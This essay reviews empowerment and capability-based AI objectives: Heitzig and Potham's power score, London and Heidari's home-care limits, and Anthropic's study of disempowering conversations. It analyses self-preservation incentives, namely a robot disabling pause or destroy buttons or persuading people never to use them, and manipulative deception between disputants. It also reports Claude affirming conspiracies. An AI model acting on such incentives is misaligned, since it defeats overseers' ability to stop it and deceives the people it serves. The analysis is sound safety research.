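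The trained assistant is compared with one that acts at random. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. The percentages are shares of layouts, so they don't measure how much control bystanders lost. They are good evidence that helping one person can easily reduce another's options, but they don't show how often this would happen in an office or a hospital.

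Yang and colleagues back up the experiments with a theorem. Suppose some of the assistant's actions help the user and cost the bystander at least δ each. If the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the random one, by a total of η over the run, and the bystander gains at most ε in other ways, then the bystander loses control overall whenever

ηδ > ε

If ten extra actions each take 0.3 bits from the bystander, and the bystander gains at most 2 bits in other ways, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem mostly just adds up gains and losses, but it shows that this loss can happen without any single action having a dramatic effect and without anyone intending it.

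One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained control in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts, with no significant change in the rest. Bystanders also reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs less often.

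The sum would let one person's gain outweigh another's loss. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that there is no obvious way to choose the weights. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander could take, which is easy to program in a grid with one bystander but much harder on a real street.

### Cannell's case for empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks that empowering people is almost all an aligned AI would need to do. Although people want very different things, nearly all long-term plans go better with more health, wealth, knowledge and influence. An AI that gave people more of these would therefore help them without its designers having to write down a detailed account of human values. Cannell thinks such an account would be dangerous if it were slightly wrong or if people's values later changed, because the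 AI could make the mistake permanent. Sen objects to a fixed list of capabilities for a similar reason.

Cannell adds that the idea requires little new technology, because any very capable AI will need some way to estimate its own power over the future and could use the same method to estimate people's power. Many technical objections to an AI that empowers people would therefore apply equally to an AI that seeks power for itself.

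Mathematicians can test part of this argument, the claim that more empowerment helps with whatever goal a person turns out to have. Ji and colleagues considered an agent that learns a set of behaviours first, finds out later which states are rewarding, and then picks the best behaviour it has. If the world has a limited number of distinct states and the agent has no reason to expect any of them to matter more than another, they proved that its average reward J satisfies

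J ≥ I / (0.8 × √(2π)) ≈ I / 2

where I is the mutual information between its choice of behaviour and the later state, in units based on natural logarithms. More information therefore guarantees a higher minimum reward. It does not guarantee a higher reward, and Ji and colleagues describe a case where the situation with less empowerment is the better one to be in.

The guarantee disappears when some states matter more than others. Empowerment can then be arbitrarily high and bring almost no benefit. The same can happen when states differ only slightly. If the state includes the exact temperature, a shower with 1,024 settings, all within a hundredth of a degree of each other, gives 10 bits of empowerment. A shower with only hot and cold gives 1 bit, but almost everyone would prefer it. A measure based on people's possible goals would correctly rank the second shower higher.

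One of Cannell's readers suggested a more sinister case, in which a person is forced to sit at a box that scrambles every key she presses and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her actions would have enormous influence, but she could not use them to bring about anything she wanted. Cannell had already noticed a milder version. Some string of characters would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if you typed it now, so on a simple reading of the formula that money counts as yours. Cannell's answer is to count only the actions that a person could realistically work out, which brings empowerment closer to Sen's idea of a real opportunity. This would also solve the case of the scrambling box, but not the shower case.

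The main dispute was about what people want. Cannell argued that curiosity, social status and even fun largely derive from empowerment, because creatures with these drives became better at controlling their surroundings. A critic replied that this confuses why a desire evolved with what it is for, and that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Suppose a drug would end Ruth's back pain without enabling her to do anything new. An AI that aimed only to empower her would have no reason to give her the drug, and would have a reason to withhold it if it also made her slightly drowsy.

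The critic also doubted the evolutionary story, because newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. The critic argued that a baby with only a general drive for control couldn't know which movements would be useful later, so animals must inherit more specific drives. Cannell answered that bats and humans have different arms, so the same general drive would lead them to discover different movements. But even if Cannell is right about babies, it doesn't follow that adults want relief from pain only as a means to control.

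Another reader, Charlie Steiner, argued that an AI that aims to make you powerful would oppose your using up that power, and would do best if it could persuade you to want nothing but power. Cannell replied to the second point, fairly convincingly, that an AI that really empowers you also gives you power over itself, and that a very capable one could increase your resources faster by earning them than by changing your character.

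Cannell largely conceded the objection about spending. Someone who spends $100 on a meal to eat alone at home gives up a little future control for an evening's pleasure, and an AI that maximised long-term empowerment would always advise against it. Cannell accepted that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, and proposed that the AI learn the short-term part separately, from people's own values. Cannell expected the short-term part to be easier to learn, and thought such conflicts were rarer than they seem, since a meal with friends also builds relationships that may be useful later.

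With this concession, the AI's designers have to decide where the long term begins. One reader pointed to the hovering spacecraft as a warning. Cannell replied that the game is too short to be a fair test, because a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would keep more options by landing. That is a reasonable defence of looking further ahead, but the reader had also noted that an AI looking very far ahead will never let you spend your money.

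The division into short-term pleasures and long-term control also leaves out things people value for their own sake over many years, such as raising a child or living without chronic pain. The AI would need to know how much future control each of these is worth to the person, and Cannell had hoped that empowerment would make most such judgements unnecessary.

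## An AI objective derived from the capability approach

Klyubin and colleagues' measure of empowerment covers the effects a person can have, whether or not they would help her do something she wants. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed an AI objective based on the goals people could attain. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they rebuilt the objective from axioms and named Sen's capability approach as an inspiration. Jobst Heitzig works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham is an independent researcher.

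The AI system, called a robot, tries to put people in a position to attain whatever goals they might have, without trying to learn what those goals are. The 2026 version builds up its score in stages, from one person with one goal to a whole population over time.

### One person and one goal

A goal is any set of states of the world. Nora's goal of being at work, for example, is the set of all states in which she is at work. Her capability C to attain goal g from the present state s is

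C(g, s) = 1 if s is in g

C(g, s) = γₕ × E[C(g, s′)] if it is not

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over what might happen next, and γₕ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later success count for less. If everything ends before Nora reaches the goal, C is zero. With γₕ = 0.99, a goal she is sure to reach in three steps scores 0.97. If she has an even chance of reaching it in three steps and no chance after that, it scores 0.49.

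To calculate this average, the robot needs a model of how Nora would act if g were her goal. The model can include her mistakes, her knowledge and her surroundings, so conversion factors affect the result. The robot can also use such a model to distinguish Peter, who would get to the evening class if he wanted to, from Maya, who has nobody to look after her children.

This approach partly solves Basu's problem of freedoms that cannot coexist, because the robot averages over everything that other people might want. Suppose Maya finds a babysitter and the class has one place left. If she and Peter each have a 50% chance of wanting it, and a coin toss decides when both do, each has a 75% chance of getting the place when they want it. That is more sensible than counting both as able to attend or counting neither.

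Six axioms narrow down the form of C. For example, C can be zero only when the goal is out of reach, and it must be determined by the values of the possible next states. The axioms still allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest, saying it seemed "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" than to look for more axioms.

### Power over all possible goals

The next step combines a person's capabilities into her individual power, measured in bits:

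I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum covers every possible goal, and ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. Two goals that are certain to be achieved are worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With ζ = 2, four goals that each have a 50% chance of being achieved are worth log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, the same as a single certain goal. With ζ = 1, they would be worth as much as two certain goals.

Under one axiom, power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which requires ζ to be above 1. Under another, delaying all goals equally must not change how situations compare, which leads to the power function C^ζ. The logarithm comes from requiring a person's total power over two unrelated parts of her life to be the sum of her power over each.

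The axioms do not fix ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because k equally likely outcomes that a person cannot influence then score −log₂ k, the negative of the score for k outcomes she can choose between. But the 2026 version requires the present state to satisfy at least one possible goal, which prevents power from falling below zero. Their argument for ζ = 2 and the example with four goals both leave out this requirement.

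The most important axiom for the capability approach is neutrality, under which power depends on how attainable a person's goals are but not on which goals they are. It plays the same role as Pattanaik and Xu's condition that all single options offer equal freedom. When every goal is either certain or impossible, the formula reduces to their counting rule, expressed in bits.

Suppose Nora can get to work, the clinic or the polling station, which gives her a score of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Closing the polling station would lower her score by 0.58 bits. If the programmers treat arriving at work by red, blue and yellow bus as three different goals, she has five goals. Closing the polling station now lowers her score by 0.32 bits, while scrapping the blue and yellow buses lowers it by 0.74. A robot that had to do one or the other would get a higher score by closing the polling station.

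Heitzig and Potham recognise that goals with many more variations than others can distort the score. They suggest treating each state of the world as one goal, so that nobody needs a separate list of goals. The programmers would still have to decide whether buses of different colours make different states.

The 2026 formula can also give a high score to someone who has no choice. Suppose guards move a prisoner through eight cells, one at each step, and she has eight possible goals, one for being in each cell. She will reach them all, so with γₕ = 0.99 and ζ = 2 she has 2.90 bits. A free person who could walk from one room directly to any of seven others would have 2.97 bits. The 2025 version can avoid this problem, because its paper recommends choosing goals so that any course of events satisfies exactly one of them.

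### Combining people's power

The present power of a whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers everyone and ξ (xi) controls how strongly the robot favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, each person contributes 1 divided by her effective number of goals, and the robot tries to make the total of these fractions small. This is the strong priority rule (ε = 2) from the example of the county's grant, applied to numbers of goals.

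Suppose Ruth and Owen can each attain two goals, so their fractions add to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ruth loses one of her goals, her fraction rises to 1, and the total is above 1 however much Owen gains. No gain to Owen can therefore make up for taking Ruth's last bit. Heitzig and Potham connect this to minimal individual rights, and accept that so much aversion to inequality might seem extreme.

However, it protects Ruth much less than a right would. If Nora also has two goals, the three fractions add up to 1.5. Taking Ruth's last bit and giving Owen and Nora five goals each reduces the total to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the robot should do it. In general, the formula guarantees that gains to k other people with one bit each cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if

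k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Protecting Ruth against gains to a million such people would require a ξ of about 20, and the score would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power. Nussbaum's entitlements, by contrast, do not weaken as more people stand to gain from violating them.

The robot accepts trades more readily when they don't take someone's last bit. With ξ = 1, it could take one of Ruth's 20 goals to give Owen two more if he also had 20, or five more if he had 40.

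The form of P follows from axioms that treat people alike, keep comparisons independent of anyone whose power does not change, and limit how far one person's gain can offset another's loss. Under another axiom, which Heitzig and Potham call disempowerment focus, adding an infinitely powerful person leaves P unchanged. Under the resulting formula, adding anyone with finite power lowers P. For example, P is 0 for two people with one bit of power each, and adding a third person with ten bits lowers it to −0.0014. A robot that could affect the size of the population would therefore have a reason to discourage births. This does not arise in the model, which keeps the set of people fixed, but Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics to cause problems in very large settings.

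Including everyone in the objective at least gives the robot a reason not to sacrifice bystanders. The assistants that Yang and colleagues tested often sacrificed them when serving only one user.

### Time, risk and soft maximisation

The robot also has to consider how its actions affect people's power in the future. Its long-term score from time t is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) × 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ]

where the sum covers all times u from t onwards. The discount factor γᵣ makes later power count for less, η (eta) discourages large changes in power over time, and ρ (rho) discourages risk. With η and ρ both equal to 1 and no discounting, a population that has 1 bit of power in each of two years scores 0. If it has 0 bits in one year and 2 in the other, it scores −0.32, although the average is the same.

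The axioms do not require this preference for stability. They also allow a robot that is indifferent to changes over time, or one that prefers them, and they allow the same three attitudes to risk. Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious version in both cases. The designers also have to set γₕ, γᵣ, ζ, ξ, η and ρ, so they make many of the moral judgements themselves.

Finally, the robot chooses an action a with a probability proportional to

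2^(βᵣQ(a))

where Q(a) is the action's long-term score in bits. At βᵣ = 0, it picks every action equally often, and as βᵣ rises, it picks the best one more and more reliably. If one of two actions scores 3 bits and the other 2, it takes the better one 67 per cent of the time at βᵣ = 1 and 97 per cent at βᵣ = 5.

Heitzig and Potham use soft maximisation because their score will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those aspects to very bad levels, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. They also use it because they want the robot to explore enough to improve its model of the world.

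Because of this precaution, the robot will sometimes take actions that it correctly predicts will be terrible. Suppose it has to choose between two actions, one of which is ten bits worse. At βᵣ = 1, it takes the worse one about once in 1,025 decisions, so it has a 62 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions. The 2025 paper describes a similar problem with a switch that destroys the world. One remedy it suggests is to let the robot plan as if it will often make mistakes, but act with a higher βᵣ.

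Soft maximisation also makes the robot's actions more random, and a robot that acts at random is not necessarily as harmless as the ignorant system that Marklund and colleagues described. Random actions would probably do no damage in a small simulated room, but they could in the control room of a power station.

### Menus, confirmations and labelled buttons

Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of helpful behaviour from the score. The robot will not offer a person as many options as possible, because she might pick the wrong one. In their model, a person with k options picks the right one with probability

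e^βₕ / (e^βₕ + k − 1)

where βₕ measures how reliably she chooses. Each new option adds a goal but makes her less likely to attain the others. Her power is greatest when

k ≈ (e^βₕ − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With βₕ = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number of options is about six. Six options give her 1.09 bits and 24 give her 0.50, which fits Iyengar and Lepper's experiment, where shoppers were more likely to buy jam from a display of six than from one of 24. The best number depends on the value placed on reliability as well as on human error, since it grows without limit as ζ approaches 1.

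The formula does not help the robot decide which options to offer. If Jill had 24 possible careers and the robot offered her six, any six would get the same score, even if engineering was not among them.

The robot will sometimes ask a person to confirm an order. Suppose she makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, and any inconsistent answer takes her back to the start. Asking for one confirmation reduces the chance that she gets the wrong result in a single round from 10 to 1 per cent, but adds delay. With γₕ = 0.99, her capability to get what she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. In the 2025 version it asked twice, because that calculation did not discount the final round.

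Binding commitments can also increase people's power. Suppose a robot can make tea or open a window for Ruth, and has two unlabelled buttons. If she has to guess, she has an even chance of getting whichever she wants, so with ζ = 2 her power is log₂ (2 × 1/4) = −1 bit. A robot that always made tea would give her 0 bits, and one with reliable, labelled buttons would give her 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that a fully maximising robot does at least as well by committing to its best plan in advance, if the person is perfectly rational and her possible goals do not concern the commitment itself.

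The 2025 version encourages the robot to make commitments by having it assume that people expect the worst from it unless it has ruled that out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism.

They also expect the robot to follow social norms, because people can pursue their goals more easily when others behave as expected. The robot will usually, but not always, divide resources equally. For example, if a full unit of a resource gives a person 1 bit and half a unit gives only a quarter of a bit, then with ξ = 1 the robot scores higher by giving the whole unit to one of two people and nothing to the other.

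### The key and the door

The only experiment is in the 2025 paper and had one robot and one simulated person in a small grid. The person's goal was a square behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot was not given this goal and treated every open square as a possible goal.

The program first learned how the person would try to reach each square, then trained the robot to increase the person's long-term power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and a final βᵣ of 5. Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times from different random starting points. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

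This shows that the robot can discover a useful sequence of steps without a reward for any particular goal. But Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant had already learned to open a door using a simpler measure of choice, and Heitzig and Potham did not compare their robot with any alternative. The experiment included only one person, so it could not test how the score divides power among people. The robot also had no opportunity to disable a pause button or deceive anyone, so the experiment did not test the behaviour that would matter most for safety.

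The 2026 paper has no new experiment. It announces a companion paper on estimating the score in larger worlds and testing the results, but that paper does not seem to have appeared yet. Nobody seems to have published an independent test or critique of this objective, although Heitzig and Potham call for "thorough, independent red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to find its failures.

### Disabled buttons and useful lies

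Heitzig and Potham acknowledge incentives that many people would not want a robot to have. In one model, a person can attain more with the robot's help than without it, and the robot can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Working buttons give the person more possible goals, so the robot has some reason to leave them working. For most settings, though, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use it or would lose too much power while the robot was paused.

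Their proof describes the person's power in bits but puts it into a formula meant for numbers of goals. If we use bits throughout and set ξη = 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to no buttons when

p < 1 / [γᵣ(2^d − 1)]

Here p is the chance at each step that the person will have the robot paused, and d is the number of bits she loses while it is paused. With γᵣ = 0.99, the robot always leaves the button working if d is 1. If d is 3, it does so only when p is below 14 per cent, and if d is 10, only when p is below 0.1 per cent. A robot that people depend on heavily would therefore be the least likely to let them pause it. This is a serious weakness in an objective meant to keep people in control, and it arises because the objective treats the ability to stop the robot as just another option.

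The robot might also deceive people about each other. Suppose Peter and Maya are in a dispute and each can insist or give way. If both insist, each has a one in six chance of attaining their goal. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a one in three chance. If both give way, each has a three in four chance. Anyone who expects the other to insist does better by giving way, so the robot can get both to give way by making each believe that the other will insist.

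With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this reduces the sum of the fractions that the robot is meant to keep small from 10 to about 3.6. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better outcome might justify the manipulation. But whoever would have insisted now has a lower chance of success, and both people have acted on a lie. Sen's process aspect of freedom would give them grounds to object even if both had gained. Heitzig and Potham propose penalising any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts, which would reduce the robot's incentive to deceive them.

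Another of their examples is a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Suppose she can attain 100 goals while awake. With γᵣ = 0.99, the robot will give her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to that. But the calculation does not depend on why comas are bad, so the robot has a similar reason to withhold the means of making other irreversible choices, including the binding commitments that Wall defends.

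The robot may also gain more power than the people it helps. If it does research and people can understand only some of its findings, it will share those and keep the rest to itself. It could make people dependent on it, unless its designers have it plan for the possibility that it will break down. Heitzig and Potham reply that such behaviour may not be undesirable, because the robot does these things only when they increase human power as the score measures it. The strength of this reply depends on how well the score measures human power.

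### What remains of the capability approach

The proposal keeps several of Sen's ideas. It measures real opportunities, includes goals that a person does not pursue, and allows for conversion factors. It also avoids the problem of adaptation, because a goal still counts for someone who has stopped wanting it.

But it drops Nussbaum's list and the idea that some capabilities matter more because people have reason to value them. Being well nourished counts as one goal among many, and so does seeing a neighbour go hungry. The robot has a reason to prevent harm only if the harm reduces somebody's power enough. If Ruth can already attain 100 goals, adding relief from her back pain raises her power by only 0.014 bits.

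Heitzig and Potham have a reasonable case for making the robot so neutral. People's goals change, and their behaviour does not reveal them reliably, so a robot that acted on its best guess could do great harm if it guessed wrong. Designers would need general information about the goals people might have, but not about what a particular person wants now, nor would they have to compile a list of fundamental capabilities. Because C can never exceed 1, nobody can dominate the total by wanting one thing with unlimited intensity.

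This argument is strongest against an AI that tries to learn each person's true preferences. It is weaker against Sen, who would have people discuss which capabilities matter instead of leaving a machine to infer them. The neutral version also relies on value judgements, but they are implicit in the choice of which differences between states count.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI safety, makes the broader criticism that nobody has found a formal way to separate good counsel from manipulation, since even true information can change a person's goals. Heitzig and Potham's objective is partly protected from this problem because it covers every possible goal, so the robot gains nothing simply by replacing one of Nora's goals with another. However, the robot is not penalised for doing so. If it persuaded her to care only about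 collecting paperclips, and she remained just as able to attain everything else, her score would stay the same.

The same essay points out that an AI can avoid shutdown by talking people out of it as well as by disabling the button. The objective could reward such persuasion. A working destroy button adds to people's power, and the robot's only reason to disable it is that someone might press it. If the robot could persuade everyone never to press the button, it could leave the button working and get a higher score than by disabling it.

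Heitzig and Potham also describe a middle way, in which the robot gradually learns which goals people are likely to have and gives those goals more weight. A capability theorist could instead give more weight to the goals people have reason to value. Either change would give up the neutrality axiom. Weighting by reasons would also bring back the disputes over lists and weights that the proposal was designed to avoid, though people could at least see the weights and argue about them.

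Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the score as a limit. The robot would help its current user with whatever she wanted, but could take an action only if it expected people's long-term power to be at least as high as if today's level lasted for ever. They warn that such limits might sometimes leave the robot with no permitted action. Mistakes in how the score counts goals would still matter, but the robot would have no reason to keep looking for new ways to raise the score.

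## Using capabilities to judge and limit AI systems

People can use capabilities to limit or judge an AI system without making them its objective. For example, the system might follow its user's instructions as long as nobody's capabilities fall below a minimum. Heitzig and Potham suggest that their score could serve as a limit, and some earlier writers on AI ethics also explored using capabilities in this way.

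*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compared six things an AI system could be aligned with: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. Interests have an advantage over preferences, because people sometimes want things that harm them and often adapt their preferences to deprivation. Gabriel thought that research on capabilities gave a fairly uncontroversial account of people's interests.

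Gabriel called the idea that AI should not damage human interests a "rough boundary condition" for acceptable systems, but did not propose maximising those interests. Punishing an innocent scapegoat might be in a society's interest and still be wrong. An account of interests also leaves open how to weigh one person's claims against another's, and whether animals and people not yet born count. Gabriel argued that people would need fair principles to settle questions like these.

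### Two limits on a home-care assistant

In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023; journal version in *Minds and Machines*, 2024), London and Heidari turned the capability approach into a formal test of what an AI system may do to a person. They start from Sen's capability set, Q. We call each combination of functionings in Q a life.

London and Heidari describe each life, b, with two lists of scores. The first, r(b), measures the person's access to basic capabilities, such as the ten on Nussbaum's list, and a threshold vector, θ, gives the minimum for each. The second, v(b), measures how well the life serves each of the person's own considered goals, rather than passing desires. London and Heidari don't add up the scores in either list, because they don't want to assume that a gain in one part of a life can always make up for a loss in another.

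Suppose Ruth is thinking of getting an AI home-care assistant. To keep the example small, we can use two basic capabilities, health and affiliation, with a threshold of 5 for each. Ruth's own goals are seeing her friends and painting. Three lives are open to her:

| Life | Health, affiliation | Friends, painting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking for friends | 5, 8 | 8, 3 |
| Painting most days | 6, 5 | 4, 8 |
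| Living on delivered meals and seeing few people | 7, 3 | 3, 7 |

London and Heidari write Q\* for the lives that meet every threshold at once:

Q\* = { b ∈ Q | r(b) ≽ θ }

Here ≽ means "at least as high on every item". Q\* contains cooking and painting but excludes living on delivered meals, because that falls short on affiliation. Because one life has to meet all the thresholds together, Q\* is empty for the poor single parent who must choose between a job and her children, even though she could reach each threshold separately.

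They also pick out the maximal lives, which are those that no other available life beats on the person's own goals. For Ruth, cooking and painting are both maximal, but living on delivered meals is not, because painting serves both of her goals better.

An interaction with the assistant changes Q into a new set, Q′. London and Heidari give two necessary conditions for the interaction to be permissible:

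- The minimum condition: if Q\* had at least one life in it before, it must still have at least one.
- The life-plan condition: for every maximal life b that the person had before, Q′ must contain a life b′ with v(b′) ≽ v(b).

Suppose the assistant locks the cooker to prevent fires and fills Ruth's day with health checks, so that the only life left to her is living on delivered meals. Her health score is higher than in either of the other lives, but no life open to her meets the threshold for affiliation. The assistant has therefore violated the minimum condition. If it locks the cooker but leaves her free to paint, it meets the minimum condition but violates the life-plan condition, because painting scores only 4 for friends and cooking scored 8. The assistant may cancel the meal deliveries, because Ruth would keep both of her maximal lives.

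The minimum condition is deliberately weak. If a person could choose among 100 possible lives that meet every threshold, an assistant could remove 99 of those options without violating the condition. London and Heidari accept this because the condition describes a social minimum, not how well a person's life is going. For someone already well above the minimum, the life-plan condition is the main limit on what the assistant may do.

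That condition is strict. Suppose the assistant could replace the cooking life with one that scores 10 for friends and 2 for painting. Ruth might be delighted, but the new life is worse on one of her goals, so it doesn't make up for losing the old one. The strictness seems right if the assistant is guessing at what she would accept. It can offer the new life while leaving the old one available, and Ruth can then choose between them herself.

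London and Heidari also let the threshold θ depend on a person's own characteristics, because a profound disability can make some minimum levels impossible to reach. They don't let it depend on her resources or the society she lives in, so a county can't use its lack of ramps as a reason to lower Ruth's threshold for moving about. But personal characteristics are harder to separate from social conditions than this suggests, since what is impossible for a person often depends on what technology and help other people provide.

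### Meaningful benefit

Meeting both conditions shows only that the assistant has not wronged Ruth in these ways. Nearly any product benefits somebody in a weak sense, by adding to what they can do. A smart speaker lets its owner play music without reaching for a phone, but for most people this does little to help them lead the life they want.

London and Heidari call a benefit meaningful if it improves either the lives in Q\*, judged by basic capabilities, or the person's maximal lives, judged by her own goals. For example, an assistant that plans Ruth's meals and orders the ingredients might leave her more time to paint on days when she cooks for friends. If it raises the cooking life from (8, 3) to (8, 5) and leaves the painting life available, the benefit is meaningful by her own goals.

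Sometimes an assistant can help by overriding a choice. London and Heidari adapt a story in which a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train and a friend pulls him off it. They think such paternalism is justified only when the intervener knows what the person would choose if well informed, the person is unaware of some relevant fact, there is no way to tell them in time, and the intervention leaves them no worse off than the mistake would. If Ruth has gone to bed with a pan on the heat, the assistant should wake her if it can and switch off the ring if it can't. It shouldn't lock the cooker permanently, since there is time to discuss that with her.

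The same framework helps distinguish several ways care can go wrong. Suppose Ruth's son installs a system that reports her movements to him, because he values her safety more than her privacy. If Ruth would rather have the privacy, this is unjustified paternalism. If he threatens to stop helping with her shopping unless she accepts the system, he is also coercing her, and if he hides how much it records, he is deceiving her. A company that kept her using the system for its own profit, regardless of the effect on her life, would be exploiting her. An audit that looked only for bias or inaccuracy could miss all of these problems, because the system may report her movements accurately and without bias.

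### Why London and Heidari did not want the test automated

London and Heidari say that they do not currently intend people to build the test into the assistant, and that they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties with doing so. They wrote the model to give AI experts and ethicists a common vocabulary. Elsewhere they warn that anyone who acts on an estimate of another person's values is likely to be overconfident and often wrong.

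The formulas in the 2023 text give another reason for caution. Suppose Ruth's health gets worse, so that none of the lives open to her meets every threshold, and the assistant then makes possible one that does. London and Heidari describe such help as the most significant benefit. But their definition of improving Q\* requires a new life to be better than one already in Q\*, and Q\* was empty. Read literally, the definition does not count this help as assistance.

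A similar problem arises with Ruth's own goals. Suppose the assistant adds a balanced life to her options, scoring 6 for friends and 6 for painting, without removing any others. London and Heidari's explanation counts a new way of pursuing her plans as assistance, but their formula does not count this one, because (6, 6) scores lower than (8, 3) on friends and lower than (4, 8) on painting. A human reader can see what they meant in both cases and could easily repair the definitions, but a program that checked only the formulas would give the assistant no credit for what may be its most valuable work.

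The model also covers less than a deployed assistant would need. It applies only to competent adults at one moment, and it has no rule for conflicts between people, such as Ruth and a paid carer whose hours the assistant replaces. For products with many users, London and Heidari suggest using the common or average life plans of the intended group, though they warn that this could favour people who are already privileged. Such plans could also fail Ruth because few other users care about painting.

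### Scoring systems against a list

Other researchers have proposed numbers that a regulator or developer could calculate. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Capability-Sensitive Framework for AI*, Saptasomabuddha, Nath and colleagues published a framework in *AI and Ethics* in 2025 with two limits much like London and Heidari's. A "capability floor" stops a system from pushing anyone below the threshold for an essential freedom. A "life-plan ceiling", which is also a minimum despite its name, ensures that people keep workable routes to goals that matter to them.

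The framework reportedly has a measure for each limit. A Capability-Coverage Ratio measures how far a system maintains or extends access to essential capabilities across the affected population, and a Life-Plan Alignment Score measures whether it supports the ways people pursue their goals. The You On AI Encyclopedia cites these measures as evidence that evaluating systems this way is technically feasible.

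However, a ratio for a whole population cannot ensure that each person stays above a minimum. Suppose a county has 1,000 residents and counts how many of ten thresholds each of them reaches. If one resident falls below one threshold, the share of thresholds reached drops by only one part in 10,000. The county would need to check for individual losses separately, because a good average could hide them.

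*CARE* (2026) describes a more specialised test, for digital tools that give advice on sexual and reproductive health. The researchers started from the goal of reproductive freedom and worked back to functionings such as making informed decisions about contraception and seeking care without shame. They then chose the most relevant capabilities from Nussbaum's list, including bodily integrity and practical reason, and used them to sort 369 test questions into 11 categories. The questions are meant to test specialised chatbots, general language models and search engines.

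This is a sensible way to decide what to test, but a good answer is only a resource. *CARE* identifies low health literacy, stigma and distrust of AI as conversion factors. Researchers would have to study a chatbot's users as well as its answers to find out whether it had increased anyone's capabilities.

### Measuring disempowerment in real conversations

London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed, but people often talk to AI systems about what to believe and what to want. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma of the AI company Anthropic and three colleagues, examines how such conversations might disempower people. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

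They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the wildlife she cares about. Or she might understand the facts and her own values, but let the assistant write a public comment that misstates her position.

What the study measures is closer to one item on Nussbaum's list, practical reason, than to the range of lives a person could lead, so it is not a measure of capability sets. Under its definition, a prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values is situationally empowered, even though she has very few options. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation has lost a skill but is not disempowered.

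A transcript rarely reveals a person's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. A severe rating for belief distortion required something like confirming a delusion, while a severe rating for actions meant the user was handing over many decisions in different parts of her life.

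The main sample contained 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller Claude model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe. The system then grouped and summarised similar cases so the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

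Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate for distorted actions as one in 6,000. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed with a user that they were the target of an organised conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people appeared to send word for word.

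The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. After sending a message, some users said "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because users may not return to say they regret taking advice, or may still believe a false story and so see nothing to regret.

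The figures depend heavily on the classifier. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. The classifier could also have missed many real cases. The researchers say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates, and they published their prompts so that others could repeat the work with other assistants.

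The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret.

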